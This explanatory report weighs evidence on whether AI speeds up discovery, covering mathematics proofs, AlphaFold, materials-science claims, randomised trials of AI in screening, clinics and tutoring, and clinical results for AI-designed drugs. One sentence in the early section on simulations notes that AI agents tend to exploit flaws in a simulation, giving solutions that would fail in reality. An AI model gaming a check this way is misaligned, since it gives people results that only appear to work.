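Suppose an AI produces ideas for $1 each and one in 1,000 is right. If checking each idea also costs $1, each correct idea costs about $2,000. If checking each idea costs $1 million, each correct idea costs about $1 billion, and making the ideas free would save almost nothing. Choosing better ideas to test would help. If one in ten of the tested ideas were right, the cost would fall to about $10 million.

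Mathematicians with access to Lean can therefore afford an AI that is usually wrong. The AI also gets an immediate verdict on each attempt and can use it in the next one. Tomašev and colleagues give examples of fields where the verdict takes much longer:

| Idea to check | What the check requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A proof written in Lean | A computer | Minutes to hours |
| A drought-resistant crop | Fields in several climates | One or more growing seasons |
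| A treatment for a chronic disease | Volunteers, doctors and long-term monitoring | Years |
| A theory in particle physics | Time on a very large machine, or a new machine | Years, if somebody has to build it |

Tomašev and colleagues think the two obvious ways to avoid slow experiments both have limits. An AI could search existing data, such as health records, but these can reveal that two things occur together and usually can't establish that one causes the other. It could also run simulations, but these are often crude, and AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit a flaw in the simulation and would fail in reality. Both methods are still useful for deciding which ideas deserve a real experiment.

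AI could make some clinical trials harder to run by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. Each trial would then have fewer people to recruit from, and recruitment is already a common cause of delay. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computing has become cheaper.

Checking can become cheaper, however. Sequencing a human genome costs several orders of magnitude less than it once did. Tomašev and colleagues expect fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can automate or outsource their experiments.

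They work at Google DeepMind, which sells AI for science, but their argument stresses what AI cannot do alone, so this interest is a weak reason to doubt it. A better objection is that easy checking does not explain the timing. Lean has existed since the early 2010s, but the famous proofs came only in 2026. As recently as August, Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it improved a known result about how many zeros lie on the critical line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematics needed both easy checking and much better models. Better models could also help biology by raising the share of ideas that survive testing.

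### AlphaFold and protein structures

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known scientific result from AI outside mathematics. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of experiments for many proteins in CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures before the experimental results are published. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since put more than 200 million predictions in a free database. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

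AlphaFold fits the argument about easy checking, even though determining protein structures by experiment is slow. Experimenters had already determined the structures of more than 170,000 proteins over about 50 years. DeepMind could train its system on these, and CASP could test it against new ones straight away. Few other problems in biology have such a large collection of reliable answers.

AlphaFold 2's effect on later research is harder to measure than its accuracy. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This suggests that the predictions led to more laboratory work instead of replacing it. But researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold, and early users may differ from their colleagues in ways that a statistical comparison misses.

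Experiments are still necessary. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes with experimental data in 2024 and found that even some very confident predictions were partly wrong. They recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses. Even a correct shape is only an early step towards a medicine, because it doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

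### AI research agents and robot laboratories

Unlike AlphaFold, which answers one type of question, newer systems propose what to investigate. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of agents that generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists the co-scientist's proposals for new uses of existing drugs among recent achievements of AI. In laboratory tests, some of the drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, slowed the growth of cancer cells.

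The AI co-scientist's most widely reported success concerned pieces of DNA that spread between different species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying them. When they asked the co-scientist how the DNA spreads between species, its top hypothesis within two days was the one they had confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published: the DNA travels in particles that take their tails from different viruses. However, the same group had published a paper in 2023 showing that this kind of DNA takes tails from viruses. The case is good evidence that AI can combine published facts quickly, but "two days instead of ten years" is misleading because the AI had a large hint and the decade included all the experiments.

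In October 2025, Google and Yale University reported that a model trained on data from individual cells had simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only when a small amount of interferon, an immune signal, was present. In human cells in a dish, the combination of silmitasertib and interferon increased a marker of this visibility by about 50%. Nobody had yet tested it in patients for this purpose.

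Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Tomašev and colleagues note that such viruses could help against antibiotic resistance. The researchers tried to build about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. That success rate of about 5% is impressive for whole genomes, and it was good enough because the team could test every design in a few days.

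Robot laboratories are meant to make such testing routine. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it began with. In work published in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins without living cells and cut the cost of producing one test protein by about 40%.

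Both projects had a clear number to improve and a machine that could measure it within hours. Many experiments have neither.

### GNoME and A-Lab

Discoveries made with AI need to be counted carefully, as two examples from materials science show. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were likely to be stable. The company compared this to almost 800 years' worth of knowledge. In the same week, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, a robot laboratory that chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and used X-rays to identify what it had made. The team reported that A-Lab had produced 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it tried to make.

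Chemists objected to both claims. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. They also argued that a predicted crystal should not count as a material until someone has shown that it has a function.

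DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals independently. That is good evidence that many of the predictions are right, but it does not address the complaint about usefulness.

The criticism of A-Lab was more serious. A group led by Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University reviewed its results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns very poor. The predictions also assumed that each metal in a compound has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but different metals often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

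Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. He said the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do without people, and defended that achievement. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A-Lab made a real advance in automation by planning and carrying out hundreds of steps by itself, but the claimed number of new materials, which was the figure most people had heard, shrank.

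In mathematics, too, novelty is harder to check than correctness. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions that the keeper of the list did not know about. The proof checker Lean could have confirmed that those solutions were correct, but not that they were new.

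### Failures, counterfactuals and benefits

Companies tend to publish their AI systems' successes but not their failures, so the success rate is usually unknown. One exception is a test of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on 8.

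More recent announcements rarely include such figures. When OpenAI released solutions to ten major problems in summer 2026, it said the computing needed to find them would cost about $2,000 at its public prices. One of its researchers, Noam Brown, added that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* by thezvi. The $2,000 covers only the solved problems. Likewise, more than half of the text that the agents generated in the September effort went into problems other than Navier–Stokes.

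What would have happened without AI also varies from case to case. Navier–Stokes was the Millennium problem that mathematicians expected to be solved next. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain had already built infinite speeds out of an endless series of smooth layers, and the remaining step was to make the outside force smooth as well. AI probably brought that proof forward by years rather than generations. The Riemann hypothesis is a stronger case for AI having made a difference, because mathematicians had failed to resolve it since 1859.

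Without AI, a proof of VP ≠ VNP might have taken decades. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the advance went far beyond the techniques people had before, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). But Anthropic announced its proof only about four hours before another company announced one, so without Anthropic the result would have come about four hours later. If several companies are close to the same discoveries, a well-funded government project might add little.

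Even a correct and important discovery may not help anyone soon. The Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. On November 24, OpenAI proved a potentially more useful result about how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers, a calculation used in both AI and scientific simulation. The new method needs about n^2.25 steps for a grid with n rows and columns, compared with about n^3 for the method taught in schools. But these formulas describe what happens as n becomes very large. The practical savings depend on how efficiently the method runs on real hardware, as Root.cz points out, and engineers have not yet determined that.

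## Randomised trials of AI in clinics, classrooms and laboratories

Randomised trials can show what people would have achieved without AI, which records of AI-assisted discoveries rarely do. Researchers choose at random who is offered the AI, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, such as motivation. If their results differ by more than chance can explain, the difference is the effect of offering people the AI.

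Comparisons can mislead when people aren't assigned to groups at random. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths website with an AI tutor that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, a difference equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the pupils who practised more may have been keener, and might have done better anyway.

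### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI on a narrow task, finding breast cancer in mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other.

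In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, which the researchers defined as less than a 20% increase in interval cancers. They estimated a 12% decrease, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The result narrowly met the researchers' standard but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The news site ecancer overstated the finding when it wrote that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

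Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while the number of cancers found at screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

By these figures, radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Only a comparison of deaths over many years could settle the question.

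The trial covered one country and one round of screening. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results and that poorer health systems might be unable to adopt the method. Saving radiologists' time is still valuable wherever they are scarce.

### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who are trained to diagnose and treat but are not doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes in the background and warns them of possible mistakes with a traffic-light signal. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool, she would have sent a sick child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

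*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Researchers then ran a randomised trial to test whether the tool helped patients. They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, according to the medical news site ReachMD. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that chance can easily explain. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinicians' notes and decisions, and that the trial's leaders considered it safe. Spending on antibiotics also fell.

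The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Each group had about 5,000 patients, and treatment failed for about 2% of them, or 100 people. If AI prevented a tenth of these failures, the groups would differ by only ten patients. Epocrates, a medical reference service, estimates that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever advice the clinician gets, and a 14-day count can miss the benefit to a child who needs surgery months later. The result still makes a dramatic short-term improvement unlikely.

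### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Gemini's tutoring mode in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the tutor made by the education charity Khan Academy. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

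| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | Pupils behind in maths in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates of 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks of lessons | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Setting | Lessons that teachers planned around the tutor | Daily remedial sessions, with the tutor one click away | Course website, with use left to students |
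| Actual use | 69% took part for at least 12 hours | 96% tried it, but most seldom used it | About 15% tried it |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside company | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 across all courses |

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in half of their weekly maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a discussion. Gemini's messages were mostly guiding questions, and only 2.1% gave a direct solution. The learning gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google and Fab AI equate it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, a figure that is large partly because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically progress little in a year.

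Google helped to run this trial of its own product, although it registered the analysis in advance and hired an outside company to write and administer the tests. A bigger problem is that students in the Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and had newly structured lessons. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but taught as usual, so the trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the other changes. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49.

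Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The trend that Google and Fab AI report implies that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI tutors could raise average scores while widening the gap between strong and weak pupils.

The Tennessee pupils were all behind in maths, and they gained about as much as pupils do from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Records of their messages suggest this was because they made little use of Khanmigo. The median pupil wrote to it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Pupils who don't understand a problem often can't say what they don't understand, which makes it hard to start a useful conversation with a tutor.

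Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasises another figure from the study, a gain of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. This is a fair estimate of what the programme does for pupils who stay in it, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the gain. The programme as a whole looks like good value at about $15 per pupil per year, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars for a gain of roughly 0.3.

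The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that students whose instructors had the assistant got lower grades and took much less part in online activities such as quizzes and discussions. They suggest that the assistant may have displaced these activities. Bartanen (2026) objects in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that hardly anyone used it. About 15% of students with access ever opened it, and around 40% of those used it for only one session. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students instead of simply answering them.

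Arithmetic supports this objection. If the whole loss fell on the 15% who used the assistant, their grades must have dropped by roughly 2 to 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom few per cent of the class. A few brief chats are very unlikely to have done that. Access may have changed how instructors taught, or, with only 30 instructors, the two groups may have differed by chance. The trial is poor evidence that using an AI tutor does harm, though it is a good reason not to assume that access helps.

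A larger university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated clients. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations across 7,200 students. The exams were mostly on paper and supervised, so students could not use AI to answer them. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their classes. Maryland's instructors could also adapt their assistant, but few changed its default mode, so letting instructors tailor a tool probably helps only if they do so.

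The measured effect of AI on learning can depend on whether students still have the AI when researchers test them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave hints avoided the harm.

AI can teach well under favourable conditions. In *StudentBench* (2026), which had 2,383 participants, an hour with an AI tutor improved performance on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, as much as an hour with a human tutor did. Schools would also have to get pupils to spend that hour with the tutor, which is harder.

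### Laboratory novices and experienced programmers

No trial has yet randomly assigned powerful AI to some research institutes and compared their discoveries with those of institutes without it. Existing trials cover much smaller parts of research work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of biology techniques. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

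People with AI got further through the intermediate steps. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading instructions. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It still suggests that a lack of hands-on skill limits what good advice can achieve. A trained biologist already has that skill and might gain more from the same advice.

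An older trial of programmers shows how quickly such results can date. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

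METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the plausible range included no effect. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the true gain was probably larger, and METR decided to change the design. Trials like this become harder to run as a tool becomes more useful, because fewer people agree to work without it.

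### Where gains appear, and where they fade

The trials give some support to the idea that AI helps most when it has a narrow task, a working institution around it and people who use it. In MASAI, which had all three, the software did one job within a programme that already invited women for screening and treated those who had cancer. A chatbot tutor can do many things, but teachers in Sierra Leone narrowed its task by planning each lesson. Errors at Penda Health fell only after it fitted its tool into clinicians' routines and encouraged them to use it.

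The Tennessee trial had a narrow task and a mandatory daily session, but the tutor got little real use. Heavy use doesn't guarantee better learning either. In a trial with 193 teachers at private schools in Turkey, teachers used an AI assistant mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement did not change, but their pupils found lessons less interesting, and the pupils of weaker teachers scored lower, according to KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The study's lead author suspects that weaker teachers used the material unchanged, while stronger ones treated it as a first draft.

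These explanations are plausible, but researchers proposed them after seeing the results. To test them properly, they would have to randomly assign different levels of supervision or use. Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which of their instructors' designs worked best.

A second pattern matters more for the claim that faster research solves problems. Effects tend to be clearest close to what the AI does, and weaker or less certain further along the chain:

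| Trial | Close to the AI's task | Further along |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | More cancers found at screening | No clear fall in interval cancers; effect on deaths unknown |
| Kenya | Better notes and treatment decisions | No clear change in treatment failure |
| Laboratory novices | More intermediate steps completed | No more people finished the core tasks |

Weak links would produce this pattern, because a better diagnosis helps only if the patient can get and follow the right treatment. Trials that are too small would also produce it, because later outcomes are often rarer and have many other causes, so detecting the same proportional improvement takes far more people. The trials can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

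### Long-run effects, newer models and whole systems

Most of these trials lasted between a few weeks and a school year, which is too short to show whether pupils remember what they learned or whether clinicians who rely on AI gradually lose their own skills. Such a loss might not be noticed until the AI failed.

Trials also take so long that their results are usually for old models. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model with a newer one during the trial. Better models should give better advice, so these results probably understate what current systems could do in the same setting, though better models would help less with pupils who never open the tutor.

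A trial also leaves the surrounding system mostly as it was. MASAI shows that AI can cut the work of reading mammograms by almost half, but not what a health service would do with the time saved. The service could screen more women, shorten the wait for other scans or employ fewer radiologists, and each choice would have a different effect on health. The Kenyan clinics added AI to an ordinary visit. Nobody has yet tested at scale a health system designed around AI, in which patients might consult the AI at home and visit a clinic only for examinations and treatment.

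## How AI-designed drugs fare in clinical trials

AI-designed drugs go through the same human trials as other drugs, so drug development is the most direct test of whether faster research leads to treatments. So far, AI-designed drugs seem to do better than others in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but nobody has shown that they do better in Phase 2, where many drugs turn out not to work.

### Trial phases and the "AI-designed" label

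AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures, which come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Participants | What it tests | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First signs of effect, and side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
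| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it beats the alternative, and safety at scale | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

After Phase 3, the company sends its evidence to a regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that about 6 of every 100 drugs that start Phase 1 pass every stage it lists.

Other estimates of the average success rate differ. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, puts it at 52% in Phase 1 and 29% in Phase 2, according to Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*, an article for investors. Reviews often give 40–65% for Phase 1. Whether AI-designed drugs beat the average therefore depends partly on which estimate one uses.

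The label "AI-designed" has no agreed definition. It can mean that AI identified the biological target (usually a protein that the drug should block or activate), designed the molecule that acts on the target, or only helped chemists choose among molecules they already had. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that the FDA does not record which drugs AI helped to discover, so every count depends on the criteria of whoever does the counting. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the label inconsistently and supply much of the data on results themselves. This makes it easy to credit AI when a drug succeeds and to describe the drug as an ordinary one when it fails.

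### Success rates so far

The most quoted figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which found that 80–90% of drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI succeeded in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2.

Both figures come from few drugs. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Even if those 24 were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. That range is above the 40–65% in the reviews, but it includes the FDA's 70%.

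The Phase 2 figure is much less certain. The investment data firm PitchBook also gives 40%, but based on only 10 completed trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. Researchers would need results for about 140 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from the usual 29%.

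IntuitionLabs reports that an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, and only eight had completed Phase 2.

Newer estimates of success rates agree fairly well about Phase 1 but not about Phase 2:

| Analysis | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 80–90% | About 40% | 24 drugs in Phase 1, fewer in Phase 2 |
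| *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 129 drugs that had entered human trials |
| IQVIA Institute, 2026 | 75% | About the same as without AI | A small set of programmes at small companies |
| Oliver Wyman | – | 45% | 46 programmes, about half of them still running |

Heffernan reports the figures from the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The journal's 19.5% may make AI look worse than it is. The figure is too low if the analysis counted drugs still in Phase 2 as not having succeeded. Also, more than half of the 129 drugs were for cancer, an unusually hard field. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that a cancer drug has less than a 5% chance of getting through all three phases.

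The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health data company, made the fairest comparison, because it compared AI programmes with others at companies of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the 75% as a substantial advantage over those companies. Roland also sees the ordinary Phase 2 result as mildly good news, because more drugs would have failed in Phase 2 if AI were only getting weak ones through Phase 1. But the sample was small, too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to analyse, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

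Even the advantage in Phase 1 may come from the choice of projects rather than from better molecules. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Researchers would have to compare drugs made with and without AI for the same targets to separate the two explanations.

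### What higher success rates would change

A drug's chance of approval when it enters Phase 1 is the product of its chances at each later stage:

P(approval) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in Phases 1 and 2, and p₃ is the chance of getting through both Phase 3 and regulatory review. PitchBook puts the overall chance of success at about 8% today. Combined with the industry group's rates of 52% for Phase 1 and 29% for Phase 2, this implies a p₃ of about 53%. The table below keeps p₃ fixed and changes p₁ and p₂.

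| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Chance of approval | Drugs entering Phase 2 per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 8% | 6.5 |
| Phase 1 as IQVIA found with AI | 75% | 29% | 12% | 6.5 |
| Nothing fails in Phase 1 | 100% | 29% | 15% | 6.5 |
| Phase 2 success doubles | 52% | 58% | 16% | 3.3 |
| Midpoint of Jayatunga and colleagues' Phase 1 range, with their Phase 2 rate | 85% | 40% | 18% | 4.7 |
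| Rates from *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% | 8% | 9.7 |

PitchBook predicts that AI could raise a drug's chance of approval from about 8% to 18%, and the formula gives the same result with Jayatunga and colleagues' figures. With the rates from *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, an AI-designed drug has the same chance as any other. The data can't yet rule out either result, so nobody knows whether AI has improved a drug's overall chances.

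Doubling the success rate in Phase 2 would raise the chance of approval more than eliminating every failure in Phase 1. A higher success rate in Phase 1 also would not reduce the number of Phase 2 trials behind each approved drug. If that were the only improvement, producing ten times as many new medicines would take about ten times as many Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital said in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) that those two phases account for the biggest costs in the whole process.

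### The drugs furthest along

The FDA may already have approved an AI-designed drug, depending on how the term is defined. On September 23, 2026, it approved lirafugratinib for some patients with bile duct cancer whose tumours have a change in the FGFR2 gene. Relay Therapeutics discovered the molecule with Dynamo, a platform that combines computer methods with laboratory experiments. Relay calls it the platform's first approved medicine and says that Dynamo's machine learning models learn from each round of design. AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its list on November 18, still states that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval as of October. Lirafugratinib probably qualifies if substantial help from AI is enough, but probably doesn't if AI has to have proposed the target or the molecule.

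The trial that the FDA (2026) relied on had 116 patients and no comparison group. Tumours shrank substantially in 46% of patients, and the typical response lasted 11.8 months, according to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug. These tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so the drug clearly has an effect. But without a comparison group, the trial can't show how much longer the drug helps patients live. Few people will need it, because doctors diagnose bile duct cancer in about 8,000 Americans a year and only some of them have the FGFR2 change.

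Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, could help many more people. It beat a placebo in Phase 3, and the FDA is due to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. Schrödinger and Nimbus invented the molecule, and Takeda now owns it. Whether it counts as AI-designed is also disputed, because Nimbus used physics-based simulation together with machine learning. The simulations use the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule should stick to its target, so unlike AI, they don't need to learn from examples.

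Rentosertib has the strongest claim to being called AI-designed. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes how the company used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. Going from the target to a molecule ready for animal testing took about 18 months. Insilico's own figure for the usual time is 2.5 to 4 years.

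In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. This is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse, but the evidence is weak. Each of the four groups, three on different dosing schedules and one on placebo, had fewer than 20 people. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and lung capacity was a secondary outcome. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

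A Phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received a dose on September 9. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare how much lung capacity patients on the drug and patients on a placebo lose in a year. Heffernan gives an estimated date of October 30, 2029 for the main results, so the trial would take about twice as long as the AI-assisted discovery did.

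Insilico calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, but Generate:Biomedicines began one in December 2025 for GB-0895, an asthma antibody it engineered with AI. Generate plans to enrol about 1,600 patients in two trials.

AI has a different role in a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck, where it chooses which features of each patient's tumour the treatment should teach the immune system to attack. Primack and Rychlewski consider this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI in medicine. The companies have announced that the treatment, combined with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, met its Phase 3 goals for keeping the cancer from returning. The result is a success for medicine that uses AI, but the treatment is hard to include in counts of AI-designed drugs because the AI makes a new selection for every patient.

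### The drugs that failed

Several AI-designed drugs were safe enough but didn't work. Verge Genomics used its AI platform to find VRG50635, a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug "failed to move beyond an early-stage trial" (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). It missed its main goal for effectiveness, and a sign of nerve damage in patients' blood rose instead of falling. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, passed its safety test in 91 adults in 2023 but missed its targets for itch and inflammation.

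REC-994 shows that early results from small trials like rentosertib's may not last. Recursion Pharmaceuticals was testing the drug for a condition in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In its Phase 2 trial, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and in 28% of those on placebo. Over a longer period, Recursion could not distinguish the drug's results from the natural course of the disease, and it ended the programme in May 2025.

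Other failures involved the molecule itself. Schrödinger stopped its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in Phase 1 after concluding that it had contributed to two deaths. Exscientia ended the trial of a cancer drug in 2023 because it doubted it could find a dose that was both effective and safe.

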